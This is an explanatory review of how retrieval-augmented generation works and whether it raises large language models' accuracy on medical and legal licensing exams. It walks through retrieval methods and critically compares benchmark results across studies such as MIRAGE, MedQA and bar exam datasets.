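# Does retrieval augmentation make large language models more reliable on legal and medical exam questions?

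## What is retrieval augmentation, and how is it tested on exams?

Retrieval augmentation gives a large language model, a program that has learned to write from a very large body of text, passages related to the question it is asked. Before the model answers, a search program looks for these passages in a collection of documents, the corpus, and the software adds the best ones to the model's prompt, the text it receives as input. Lewis and Perez (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the method its usual name, retrieval-augmented generation or RAG. They connected a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia and trained the model further to use it. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, describe a simpler version as the most widely implemented. It leaves the model unchanged and puts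 the passages before the question in the prompt.

A closed-book model, which answers without retrieved passages, relies only on its training. That training stops at some date, and models also produce plausible but false statements. Both problems matter in medicine and law, where guidelines and statutes change and errors have serious consequences. Professional exams are convenient for testing whether retrieval helps because they have answer keys and there are many of them. However, they are narrower than practice. Bar exam questions, for instance, use short fictional stories that may not resemble the facts lawyers encounter.

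### One question, step by step

*What Disease does this Patient Have?* (Jin, Pan and colleagues, 2020) includes this example from the US medical licensing exam. A 27-year-old man has had pain on urination for three days. He recently had unprotected sex on a trip to Cancún. He has type 1 diabetes, and his mother has rheumatoid arthritis. His urine tests positive for leukocyte esterase, an enzyme in white blood cells, and shows a moderate number of white cells under the microscope, but a culture is negative. The candidate must choose the most likely cause from *Chlamydia trachomatis*, lupus, the tuberculosis bacterium and the syphilis bacterium. The answer is *Chlamydia*. According to the supporting passage in *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, at least a third of men with this infection of the urethra have no evident signs of urethritis, but they generally have pyuria (white cells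 in the urine) and a positive leukocyte esterase test.

The first step, before anyone asks a question, is to split the corpus into passages short enough to search and to fit in a prompt. No single size is right, because shorter passages bring in less irrelevant text but may lose the sentence that gives them meaning. Jin and colleagues divided 18 medical textbooks into 231,581 paragraphs with an average of 55 tokens (words or pieces of words). Xiong and colleagues cut the same books into about 126,000 pieces of at most 1,000 characters, with an average of 182 tokens. Legislation has a more natural unit, the article, which Su, Hu and colleagues (2024) used in *STARD* to split Chinese legislation into 55,348 passages.

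The next step is indexing, which depends on how the retriever, the program that ranks passages, will compare them with a question. For a search by shared words, the index lists the passages in which each word occurs. The standard ranking formula for such a search is BM25. *Large Dual Encoders Are Generalizable Retrievers* (2021) explains that BM25 uses word overlap, how often a word occurs in the passage, how rare it is in the corpus and how long the passage is. In the example, a match on "leukocyte esterase" adds a lot to a passage's score because few passages contain the term, whereas a match on "patient" adds little. But BM25 cannot detect the link between "pyuria" in the textbook and "white blood cells" in the question, because the words differ. It also gives full weight to "diabetes" and "rheumatoid arthritis", which lead to passages of no use here.

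Dense retrieval tries to match meaning instead. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, used two neural networks, one for questions and one for passages. Each turns its text into an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a position in space. A common measure of the similarity between question *q* and passage *p* is the dot product of the two lists:

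score(*q*, *p*) = E₁(*q*) · E₂(*p*)

where E₁ and E₂ are the two networks. Training moves a question's embedding toward the passages that belong with it and away from others, so a phrase about white cells in urine can land near "pyuria" with no word in common. The passage embeddings do not depend on the question. The system can therefore compute them all in advance and, when a question arrives, run a fast approximate search for the nearest ones, as *Efficient Neural Ranking using Forward Indexes and Lightweight Encoders* (2023) describes. What counts as near depends on the training material. MedCPT, one of the retrievers in Xiong and colleagues' experiments, learned from 255 million clicks in the search logs of PubMed, the main database of biomedical abstracts.

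Since the two kinds of search fail on different passages, many systems run both and merge the lists. The raw scores are on different scales, so the merging uses ranks. Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009), in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, proposed a rule that is still common. Each list contributes a fraction to a passage's score, and the fractions add up:

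fused score(*p*) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of *p* in the list)

If the *Harrison's* passage comes second in both lists, its score is 1/62 + 1/62, or about 0.032. A passage on diabetic kidney disease that comes first in the word search but is missing from the other list scores 1/61, or about 0.016, so it ranks lower. The constant 60 keeps a passage that comes first in only one list from outranking a passage that ranks well in both.

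Some systems then rerank the retrieved passages. They usually do this with a cross-encoder, a model that processes the question and one passage together and scores the pair, whereas dense retrieval encodes them separately. *Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend* (2022) describes both designs. Processing them together can pick up finer connections, but none of the computation can be done before the question is known, so it is practical only for a short list of candidates. Xiong and colleagues left reranking to future work.

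Finally, the software builds the prompt. Xiong and colleagues' prompt contains an instruction to use the documents, then the retrieved passages (32 by default), the question, the options and a request to think step by step. The model returns its reasoning and a letter, and a script compares the letter with the answer key. The model can still answer without using the passages, so its choice of *Chlamydia* may or may not depend on the text from *Harrison's*.

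Including the answer options in the search greatly changes what the experiment measures. Jin and colleagues searched with the question plus each option in turn. In the example, the words "Chlamydia trachomatis" appear in option A and the textbook passage, but not in the description of the patient. A search that includes the options therefore already contains the diagnosis. It also retrieves passages on lupus, tuberculosis and syphilis, so it does not simply reveal the answer, but it narrows the possibilities to four. A doctor with a patient or a client with a legal problem has no such list. For this reason, Xiong and colleagues searched with the question alone and showed the model the options only when it had to answer. This is still easier than practice, where there are no options to choose from.

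### The exams

Five test sets recur in this research, and all of them are multiple-choice. (Some exams also have written questions, which a person or another model must grade.)

Jin and colleagues built MedQA, whose US part has 12,723 questions from licensing exams and practice tests, each with four options and one correct answer. Of 100 sampled questions, 98 described a patient. MedQA comes with 18 textbooks. Two physicians found enough evidence in them to answer 88% of a sample of questions, but a word search returned complete evidence in its first 25 paragraphs for only 24%.

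*MedMCQA* (Pal, Umapathi and Sankarasubbu, 2022) is a dataset of 193,155 questions from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training and from mock tests. The questions cover 21 subjects and average about 13 words, so they give a retriever fewer useful search terms but also fewer irrelevant ones.

Medical MMLU is a selection from Massive Multitask Language Understanding, a general test of 57 subjects. Xiong and colleagues used 1,089 questions from six of them: anatomy, clinical knowledge, professional medicine, human genetics, college medicine and college biology.

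The Multistate Bar Examination is part of the licensing process for lawyers in the United States. Each question has a short legal scenario and four possible answers. In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) assembled 1,195 questions from past exams and 1,815 from a commercial preparation book. They also assembled a corpus of about 857,000 passages, mostly paragraphs from court decisions.

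*JEC-QA* (Zhong, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) contains 26,365 questions from China's national judicial exam, which future lawyers and judges must pass. Some test a legal concept and others ask for the analysis of a case. There are 13,341 single-answer questions and 13,024 multiple-answer questions, in which several options may be correct, although Su and colleagues, who later used the set to test retrieval, describe all of it as multiple-answer. The difference affects how a score should be read, because a random guess is right on one in four single-answer questions but fewer multiple-answer ones. Four options allow 15 possible non-empty sets of answers, so if only the complete set counts, a random guess is right about 7% of the time.

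Zhong and colleagues also ran a separate search for each option, retrieving 18 passages each time, because the options of one legal question may concern different rules. Searching this way is sensible for passing the exam, but it gives the system the same advantage as in the medical example.

### Three conditions

An experiment needs at least two conditions to measure what retrieval contributes, one closed-book and one with retrieved passages. Better experiments add a third, in which the model receives a gold passage, meaning one that a human expert chose because it supports the correct answer.

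Zheng and colleagues tested all three conditions. In one of their questions, a private school fires a teacher without a hearing after he criticizes its uniform policy, and he sues for violation of his constitutional rights. The school has a state license and receives free textbooks, a tax exemption and a fifth of its budget from the state. In the closed-book condition, the model is given this story and the four answers. In the second, it is also given what the retriever found. In the third, it is given a passage on the rule under which the teacher loses: the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process does not apply to private conduct unless the private party performs an exclusively public function or the state is significantly involved.

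The three scores help separate search failures from reading or reasoning failures. Suppose a model scores 50% closed-book, 54% with retrieved passages and 70% with gold passages. Gold passages raise its score by 20 percentage points, but retrieved passages raise it by only four. Better search could recover some of the other 16. The model still misses 30% of the questions when given the supporting text, and those errors are more likely to come from its reading or reasoning. Without the gold condition, researchers couldn't tell whether the gain was only four points because the search was poor or because the right passages had little to offer.

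The comparison works only if the model is the same in all three conditions. If a small model with textbooks matches a large model without them, that is useful to a buyer, but the models also differ in knowledge and reasoning, so the effect of retrieval can't be isolated from the scores. The questions and instructions should stay the same too. Xiong and colleagues' prompts with and without retrieval differ by little more than the documents.

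The gold condition is closer to an upper limit than to a realistic target, because a gold passage can do more than state the law. For the past bar exams, law students who knew the correct answer identified the rule behind it, searched a legal database for cases that state the rule, and copied out a concise statement. For the commercial questions, Zheng and colleagues took the explanation from the answer key. The passage for the fired teacher, for example, also applies the rule to his school and concludes that licensing and state money are not significant involvement, which nearly answers the question. No court decision in an ordinary corpus would discuss the exam's own hypothetical. The researchers also put the gold passages into the corpus so that a perfect search could find them. This lets them report recall at *k*, the share of questions for which a gold passage is among the first *k*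 retrieved. A hospital or law firm, however, cannot be sure that its own collection contains the passage it needs.

The three medical exam sets in Xiong and colleagues' experiments have no labeled gold passages, so their scores show whether retrieval helped on balance, but not how often the search found the right passage.

The past bar questions also appear in auxiliary training data distributed with MMLU, so a model may already have been trained on them. That would raise its closed-book score and leave less room for retrieval to improve it. Zheng and colleagues keep the commercial questions private partly as a check on this.

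### Fixes and breaks

An average score conceals two opposite movements. Some questions that the model got wrong closed-book come out right with retrieval. These are fixes. Others go from right to wrong, perhaps because a passage about a similar disease or a neighboring statute misled the model. These are breaks. Let *a* be closed-book accuracy, *f* the share of wrong answers that retrieval fixes, and *b* the share of right answers that it breaks. The net change in accuracy is

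(1 − *a*)*f* − *ab*

The first term is the gain from questions the model had gotten wrong, and the second is the loss from questions it had gotten right. With *f* = 0.20 and *b* = 0.05, the outcomes per 100 questions are as follows.

| Closed-book accuracy | Fixes | Breaks | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 8 | 3 | +5 points |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 90% | 2 | 4.5 | −2.5 points |

Retrieval here helps a model with 60% accuracy but harms one with 90% accuracy, even though it is four times as likely to fix a given wrong answer as to break a given right one. The stronger model has few wrong answers to fix and many right ones that retrieval can break. Setting the expression to zero gives the break-even accuracy, *f* / (*f* + *b*), which here is 0.20 / 0.25, or 80%.

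These numbers are illustrative, and they hold *f* and *b* fixed while *a* changes, though in reality both may vary with *a*. The questions a strong model still gets wrong are probably hard, and a passage may not be enough for it to answer them correctly, which would lower *f*. A strong model may also be better at ignoring an irrelevant passage, which would lower *b*. The formula alone therefore doesn't show whether retrieval stops helping as models improve, but it does show how retrieval could raise one model's score and lower another's. This happened on MedMCQA in 2024, when GPT-3.5 gained about three points and the stronger GPT-4 lost about three.

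Published accuracies usually show only the net change. A gain of five points for the model at 60% could come from 8 fixes and 3 breaks per 100 questions, or from 20 fixes and 15 breaks, and the second system is far less predictable. Telling them apart requires comparing the answers question by question. Some researchers count breaks separately. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026), for example, trains a small added memory on text retrieved earlier and reports how many of the model's correct answers the memory breaks. This count needs a baseline if the model's output varies from run to run, since some answers would change on a second closed-book attempt.

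### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly. Reliability is broader, and a system can improve on one without improving on the other.

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are correct. Retrieval could worsen calibration even where it raises the score, for example if official-looking passages made the model more confident in its wrong answers too.

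Consistency means the model gives the same answer when someone repeats the question, rewords it or changes the order of the options. Retrieval adds another source of variation, because a small change in wording can change which passages the search returns.

Grounding is the degree to which the retrieved passages support the statements in the answer. A model could correctly choose *Chlamydia*, justify the choice with a passage on kidney stones, and still get full marks. It could also give a grounded but wrong answer by following a repealed statute. For a doctor or lawyer who wants to check the answer, grounding may matter as much as the option chosen.

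A reliable system should also be able to decline to answer when the evidence is poor. Most of the experiments give no credit for declining, and some don't allow it. Xiong and colleagues' prompt asks for "a definite answer", and they ran the models at temperature 0, a setting meant to make the output the same each time. Their scores therefore don't measure declining or consistency. They also did not evaluate the written reasoning. When declining earns no credit, accuracy can fall even as users receive fewer wrong answers. For example, if a system declines 10 questions out of 100, and would have answered two of them correctly and eight incorrectly, its accuracy falls by two points and its users receive eight fewer wrong answers.

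## Does retrieval raise scores on general medical exams?

The best-known evidence that retrieval improves medical question answering is a 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues. They combined five existing test sets into MIRAGE, a benchmark of 7,663 multiple-choice questions, and tested six language models on it with and without retrieved passages. They reported that retrieval improved accuracy by up to 18% and brought GPT-3.5 close to GPT-4's score without retrieval. All six models date from 2023 and newer ones have long since surpassed them, but papers from 2026 still cite the 18% figure.

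### What the 18% measures

The 18% figure is the relative improvement for one model, GPT-3.5. Its average score over the five test sets rose from 60.69% without retrieval to 71.57% with it, a gain of 10.88 percentage points, or 17.9% of the starting score. The other five models gained between 0.5 and 8.1 points.

Only three of the five sets are exams: MedQA, MedMCQA and medical MMLU. The other two, PubMedQA and BioASQ, test knowledge of the research literature. PubMedQA has yes, no or maybe questions drawn from the abstracts of research papers. BioASQ has yes or no questions, also based on published papers, from an annual competition in biomedical question answering. The table gives the change in accuracy with retrieval, in percentage points. Meditron and PMC-LLaMA are models with extra medical training.

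| Model | Medical MMLU | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −2.2 | −1.2 | −3.2 | +31.0 | +8.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | +2.6 | +1.6 | +2.8 | +31.4 | +16.0 |
| Mixtral 8×7B | +1.8 | −4.1 | +0.1 | +32.4 | +10.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | −2.8 | −2.9 | +0.5 | +8.2 | +12.8 |
| Meditron 70B | +0.5 | −2.1 | +5.9 | +3.0 | +8.4 |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | +0.4 | −1.8 | +1.7 | +0.2 | +2.1 |

The two literature sets account for about 87% of GPT-3.5's total gain. Their share is this large because the average weights every set equally, even though these two contain only 1,118 of the 7,663 questions. If every question counted equally, GPT-3.5 would gain about 5.5 points instead of 10.9, and GPT-4 would gain 0.4 points instead of 6.5.

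On the exams alone, retrieval raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points and lowered GPT-4's by 1.2 to 3.2. Five of the six models lost accuracy on MedQA. Some of these changes are too small to interpret. With 1,273 MedQA questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so GPT-3.5's gain of 1.6 could easily be chance. MedMCQA has 4,183 questions and a standard error of about 0.8 points, so GPT-4's loss and GPT-3.5's gain there are probably both real. The size of GPT-3.5's gain may be overstated, though, because it comes from the best of 30 combinations of corpus and retriever that Xiong and colleagues tried with this model.

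### Why questions written from abstracts favor retrieval

In the original version of PubMedQA, each question comes with its source abstract, which the model reads to answer. Xiong and colleagues removed these abstracts and let the models search 23.9 million PubMed abstracts instead. Each question's source abstract was still in that collection, and the retriever ranked it first for 79.6% of the questions. GPT-3.5 reached high accuracy with a single passage and got worse as more were added. The questions are very hard without any passages because they often concern the result of one study. GPT-4 scored 39.6% closed-book, compared with 33% for random guessing among three answers.

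Exam writers invent patient cases from general medical knowledge rather than from a source abstract. The relevant facts may therefore be spread over several passages, none of which resembles the question.

In the same experiments, retrieval helped on these questions only when the corpus contained the source abstracts. When GPT-3.5 searched only the textbooks, which lack those abstracts, its PubMedQA accuracy fell from 36.0% closed-book to between 25.6% and 31.0%, depending on the retriever. Its BioASQ accuracy fell from 74.3% to at most 61.3%.

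GPT-4o, a stronger model from 2024, shows the same contrast. *MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026) tested it on the same five sets and averaged five runs. Retrieval raised its PubMedQA score from 57.2% to 78.3%. On the exams, its MedQA score rose from 86.5% to 89.3%, while its medical MMLU and MedMCQA scores each fell by about half a point. The paper's results for open models need more caution. Its closed-book MedQA score for Qwen2.5-72B is 55.6%, far below what others have measured. Most of its exam scores for Meditron and PMC-LLaMA match those of Xiong and colleagues to within a tenth of a point, despite a different retriever and model settings, so they add little independent evidence.

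Retrieval seems to help with questions about official guidance, as it does with questions about abstracts. *Healthier LLMs* (2026) tested models on public health guidance, using questions that each had a target passage in the corpus. With a single retrieved passage, every model beat the best closed-book score. This is encouraging for looking up a published finding or a current guideline, but it is weak evidence about exams whose questions weren't written from the corpus.

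### Losses across five open models

*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the earlier gains extend to open models that a hospital could run itself. The study used five such models, all released in 2024, with 7 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). Four retrievers searched four corpora. The two professional corpora were 16.2 million PubMed abstracts and the 18 textbooks that accompany MedQA. The other two were Yahoo Answers, a general question-and-answer site, and HealthCareMagic, a collection of patients' questions with doctors' replies. The models received the top five passages.

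The multiple-choice part covers all 1,273 MedQA test questions, 1,000 from MedMCQA and 600 from medical MMLU. These are the average accuracies over the three sets, in percent.

| Model | Closed-book | PubMed | Textbooks | Yahoo Answers | HealthCareMagic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 75.7 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.8 | 80.9 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
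| Llama-3.1-70B | 86.4 | 86.9 | 83.6 | 86.5 | 82.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 85.6 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 84.6 |

In the multiple-choice tests by Nourbakhsh and colleagues, accuracy fell with retrieval in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and corpus, and in 12 of them it fell by more than two points. Mistral-7B lost 7.1 points with PubMed. Their summary of small and inconsistent improvements, "typically within 1–2 points", is too mild for these results, though it describes their written-answer results reasonably well. Llama-3.1-70B lost 2.8 points with textbooks and 4.1 with HealthCareMagic, although they describe the two largest models as staying within one or two points of their closed-book scores. The summary is more accurate if it refers only to the best corpus for each model, since four of the five models then stay within two points.

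A separate breakdown by retriever is even less favorable. Of its 80 combinations of model, corpus and retriever, only one beats the closed-book score, by 0.1 points. Every figure in the table above is higher than the mean of the four corresponding retriever scores, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

A more serious problem is that the small models' closed-book scores are implausibly high. On MedQA, Mistral-7B scores 77.9% and Llama-3.1-8B scores 83.8%, but *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* (2025) reports 52.3% and 63.7% for the same models. Qwen2.5-7B scores 83.7%, while *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) reports 51.3%. These gaps of 20 to 32 points are larger than the normal variation between studies. Qwen2.5-7B also scores higher than Qwen2.5-72B (81.9%), which has ten times as many parameters.

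The appendix suggests where the trouble may lie. The prompt tells the model to act as a clinical decision support assistant and give detailed responses. It doesn't ask for a letter or specify any format for the answer, and the paper doesn't explain how the researchers turned up to 300 tokens of free text into a choice among four options. Other results also point to a problem with scoring:

- When Llama-3.1-8B received ten worked examples in its prompt instead of one, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 10.1%. Random guessing would give about 25%, so the scoring method probably found no usable answer in most of the responses.
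- Llama-3.1-70B scored 81.1% on MedQA with passages from medical textbooks and 91.7% with passages from Yahoo Answers. It is hard to see how the content of the passages could explain that.

The comparison between conditions could still be sound if they all had the same scoring error. But retrieved passages make the prompt longer and may change how the model phrases its response, so some of the losses could come from answer format rather than a lack of medical knowledge. An inflated closed-book score also makes retrieval look worse, because it leaves fewer wrong answers for retrieval to correct and more right answers that it could change to wrong ones.

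The losses of the three small models are therefore weak evidence that retrieval does harm. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* even reports a gain for Qwen2.5-7B, whose MedQA score rose by 4.0 points from 51.3% with retrieval. The most believable figures from Nourbakhsh and colleagues are for Llama-3.1-70B on medical MMLU, because its closed-book score of 89.2% is close to the 87.1% measured elsewhere. With retrieval it scored between 87.5% and 90.2%, depending on the corpus, so the effect was about zero.

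### Where gains appear

*A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (Sultana, Moosa and colleagues, 2026) compared about 40 configurations of a system that searches medical textbooks. The best one raised the MedQA score of Llama3-Med42-8B, a model with extra medical training, from 55.5% to 60.5%. The gain is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.00027 on McNemar's test, which compares the number of wrong answers that became right with the number of right answers that became wrong). In this configuration, the language model first condenses the patient's story into a search query of 8 to 12 words. The system then gathers up to 150 candidate passages, a cross-encoder reranks them, and the top six go into the prompt.

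In that comparison, however, the model had to answer at once. When it reasoned step by step first, its closed-book score rose to 59.7%, and retrieval then added only 0.6 points (*p* = 0.68). A basic search, without the rewritten query or the reranking, lowered the score to 57.1%. Step-by-step reasoning and retrieval each gave nearly the same improvement on their own, but retrieval was faster. The whole test took 14 minutes with the best retrieval system and 53 minutes with closed-book reasoning.

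The best of 40 configurations will tend to look better than it is if the same questions are used to choose and measure it. Selection can't account for the whole gain, though, since even the basic search raised the direct-answer score by 2.5 or 3.5 points, depending on the embedding model. Results for Gemma 3, a general model, were less consistent. Its 16 retrieval configurations ranged from a loss of 2.2 points to a gain of 2.9.

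How the search was done affected scores about as much as whether the model searched. Reranking raised scores by 1.4 points on average and rewriting the query raised them by 0.9, while combining dense retrieval with BM25 lowered them by 1.9. The researchers split the textbooks at section and sentence boundaries. In preliminary tests, fixed-length passages had given results no better than the closed-book model's.

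Part of the benefit of rewriting the query may come from reasoning rather than better search. In the paper's example, the question describes a boy with asthma and asks which chemical mediator an experiment involves. The rewritten query already names a mediator, IL-4, so the model has begun to answer the question while writing the query.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering*, reported a larger gain with a more elaborate system, MedVRAG. It searches about 350,000 pages from research articles, stored as images to keep tables and figures intact. A language model uses short summaries to select promising pages. A second model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which can process images, then reads the ten best pages and either answers or issues a new query. It can do this for up to three rounds, keeping notes between them. Chen and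 colleagues added the components one at a time and obtained these accuracies, in percent.

| System | MedQA | MedMCQA | Medical MMLU | PubMedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-book | 71.4 | 62.4 | 83.7 | 73.7 | 72.8 |
| Text passages, one round | 74.8 | 66.2 | 86.2 | 73.3 | 75.1 |
| Page images, one round | 75.8 | 67.0 | 86.8 | 74.9 | 76.1 |
| Up to three rounds | 77.6 | 67.5 | 88.4 | 77.0 | 77.6 |
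| Notes between rounds | 79.4 | 69.2 | 88.6 | 77.2 | 78.6 |

The full system gained 5.8 points on average and 8.0 on MedQA. Unlike in MIRAGE, the gain came mainly from the exams, where it averaged 6.6 points. The corpus excluded the articles the PubMedQA questions were drawn from, and text retrieval lowered the score on that set by 0.4 points. That fits the earlier explanation, but the closed-book score of 73.7% is so far above GPT-4's 39.6% in MIRAGE that the two tests probably weren't the same. Chen and colleagues may have left the abstracts in the questions.

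Ordinary text retrieval accounts for 2.3 points of the average gain and 3.4 points of the gain on MedQA. The rest comes from page images, extra rounds and notes. Chen and colleagues did not test a closed-book model that could also work in several rounds, so some of the remaining gain may not depend on retrieval. The model that selects the pages also adds its own medical knowledge, and it scored two points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-32B when it answered the questions closed-book. All the results come from a single run without confidence intervals, and Chen and colleagues call the smaller steps suggestive.

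### Medical training instead of retrieval

Another way to give a model medical knowledge is to train it further on medical text. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) compared this method with retrieval in models of the same size. Gemma 3 4B is a general model with four billion parameters, and MedGemma 4B is a version of it with medical training. Each model answered the 1,273 MedQA questions three times with three passages retrieved from a corpus of explanations written for MedMCQA, and three times without them. The majority answer in each condition counted.

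Medical training raised accuracy from 46.4% to 53.3% (6.8 points before rounding, *p* < 0.0001). Retrieval raised the general model's score by 0.9 points (*p* = 0.56) and lowered the medical model's by 1.9 (*p* = 0.16), but neither change is statistically significant.

This is one of the few studies that report separately how many answers retrieval corrected and how many it made wrong. For the general model, retrieval corrected 156 answers and made 145 wrong. For the medical model, it corrected 124 and made 148 wrong. The scores barely changed, even though more than a fifth of the answers switched between right and wrong. Random variation can't explain this, since each model gave almost the same answers in all three runs. Adding the passages did affect the answers, but because Buskila didn't test irrelevant passages, it isn't clear how many of the changes came from the passages' content and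 how many from the longer prompt.

The experiment doesn't rule out an effect of retrieval on such models. Given the number of changed answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 1.8 points to a gain of about 3.5 for the general model, and from a loss of 4.4 to a gain of 0.7 for the medical model. Both intervals exclude a gain of five points, like the one in the textbook experiment, but the general model's interval includes a gain of two or three.

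Buskila suggests several reasons for the poor result. Licensing questions often require the candidate to combine findings, which a retrieved passage doesn't do. The explanations in the corpus are not an authoritative source. A small model may have trouble reading three passages while also solving the problem, and MedGemma may already have learned much of what the corpus contains.

Larger models in MIRAGE showed a similar pattern in 2024. Meditron 70B is Llama 2 70B with additional medical training, and its closed-book scores on the three exams were 3.9 to 7.5 points higher than Llama 2's. Retrieval lowered Llama 2's scores by nearly three points on two of the exams and raised its score by half a point on the third. Neither comparison includes cost. Medical training is expensive and must be repeated when knowledge changes, while a corpus can be updated in an afternoon. But if someone has already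 released a medical model of the right size, switching to it is probably a safer way to raise an exam score than building a search system.

### Why the results disagree

All of the following scores are for MedQA, so the type of question doesn't explain the differences.

| Study | Model | Corpus | Closed-book | With retrieval | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and colleagues | GPT-4 | Abstracts, textbooks, clinical articles, Wikipedia | 84.0 | 82.8 | −1.2 |
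| Xiong and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Same | 65.0 | 66.6 | +1.6 |
| Li and Zhu | GPT-4o | Abstracts, Wikipedia | 86.5 | 89.3 | +2.8 |
| Nourbakhsh and colleagues | Llama-3.1-70B | Textbooks | 89.1 | 81.1 | −8.0 |
| Sultana and colleagues | Med42-8B, direct answer | Textbooks | 55.5 | 60.5 | +5.0 |
| Sultana and colleagues | Med42-8B, step by step | Textbooks | 59.7 | 60.3 | +0.6 |
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, text only | Research articles | 71.4 | 74.8 | +3.4 |
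| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-32B, full system | Research articles | 71.4 | 79.4 | +8.0 |
| Buskila | Gemma 3 4B | Exam explanations | 46.4 | 47.3 | +0.9 |
| Buskila | MedGemma 4B | Exam explanations | 53.3 | 51.4 | −1.9 |

The closed-book baseline probably matters most, and it can vary widely for a single model. Llama-3.1-8B scored 31.2% on MedQA without retrieval in *Med-R³* (2025), 63.7% in *Automatic Evaluation of Healthcare LLMs Beyond Question-Answering* and 83.8% in experiments by Nourbakhsh and colleagues. These gaps are many times larger than any plausible effect of retrieval, so they must come mainly from prompts, settings and scoring. If a poor prompt lowers the baseline, almost any change to the prompt, including adding passages, may look like an improvement.

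The effect of retrieval may also depend on whether the model reasons before answering. Xiong and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning both with and without retrieval, and the small changes they found on exams agree with the 0.6-point change that Sultana and colleagues found when their models reasoned that way. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, though, because Buskila's models answered directly, which should have left room for a gain, and their scores still didn't rise.

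The corpus may account for that. In MIRAGE, all six retrieval methods raised GPT-3.5's MedQA score when searching the textbooks, by 0.9 to 2.4 points, but only two did when searching Wikipedia. American medical students use those textbooks to prepare for the exam, whereas the explanations in Buskila's corpus were written for Indian entrance exams. Still, a suitable corpus is neither sufficient nor necessary for a gain, since Nourbakhsh and colleagues found losses with the same textbooks and Chen and colleagues found gains with research articles.

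The effects of differences in the search are harder to separate. The number of retrieved passages ranged from three in Buskila's experiment to 32 in MIRAGE. Xiong and colleagues found that eight or fewer could leave GPT-3.5 below its closed-book score on exams, and both studies with three or five passages found little or no benefit. But Sultana and colleagues raised scores with six passages, chosen by reranking 150 candidates, and found that much longer contexts lowered accuracy. A few well-chosen passages may help as much as many poorly chosen ones, although no experiment here varied both number and quality together.

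Finally, many of the differences are no larger than the noise. Buskila repeated runs three times and Li and Zhu five times, which shows how much a model's answers vary but doesn't remove the uncertainty from having only 1,273 questions. If retrieval changes as many answers as it did in Buskila's experiment, a difference on MedQA must exceed about 2.7 points to be statistically significant. The differences for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and both of Buskila's models are smaller than that. The five-point gain with textbooks and MedVRAG's eight-point gain are well above it, but the textbook gain nearly disappears when the model is allowed to reason, and more than half of MedVRAG's gain comes from additions to ordinary text retrieval.

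## Does it help more on specialist and non-English medical exams?

Retrieval has helped more consistently on specialist exams than on general ones. Five studies from 2025 and 2026 covered cardiology, orthopedics, anesthesiology, radiology with radiotherapy, and a Swedish exam for doctors. In all five, models scored higher with retrieval, by 1 to 33 percentage points. The usual explanation is that models are weaker in narrow fields and smaller languages, and that a specialist corpus covers the exam material. The evidence partly supports this, but some of the largest gains were measured against baseline scores that probably understated the model's ability, and in at least one study the corpus may have contained exam questions.

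### The five studies

The broadest comparison, *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* (Tarabanis, Khurshid and colleagues, 2026), tested 14 models on 449 questions from an American College of Cardiology self-assessment program that doctors use to prepare for their board exam. Human users of the program average 78%. Each model rewrote the question as a search query and received up to 15 passages from a corpus of 14 textbooks and 109 guidelines and consensus documents. All 14 scores rose with retrieval. Nine of the gains were significant after the Holm correction, which sets a stricter threshold because running many tests makes a false positive more likely. GPT-4o's gain of 4.0 points was not significant, nor was the 1.2-point gain of DeepSeek R1, the best model both with and without retrieval.

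An earlier orthopedics study, *Evaluating retrieval augmented generation and ChatGPT's accuracy on orthopaedic examination assessment questions* (Eskenazi, Krishnan and colleagues, April 2025), tested GPT-4-turbo on 1,023 questions from a paid question bank. The retrieval corpus consisted of 13 textbooks and 28 clinical guidelines from a reading list for residents. Providing five retrieved passages per question raised the model's accuracy from 64.9% to 73.8%, almost exactly the average for the bank's human users.

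Takahashi, Kadoya and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of retrieval-augmented generation for large language models with Japanese input*, gave GPT-4o Japanese certification exams for medical physicists, radiologists and radiation oncologists. They asked six physicists and three oncologists which references they used, and built a corpus of 32 Japanese textbooks and guidelines on radiotherapy. Their system combined BM25 and dense search results by reciprocal rank fusion, then reranked them. Retrieval raised accuracy significantly on all three exams, but increased the time per answer from about 3 seconds to about 15.

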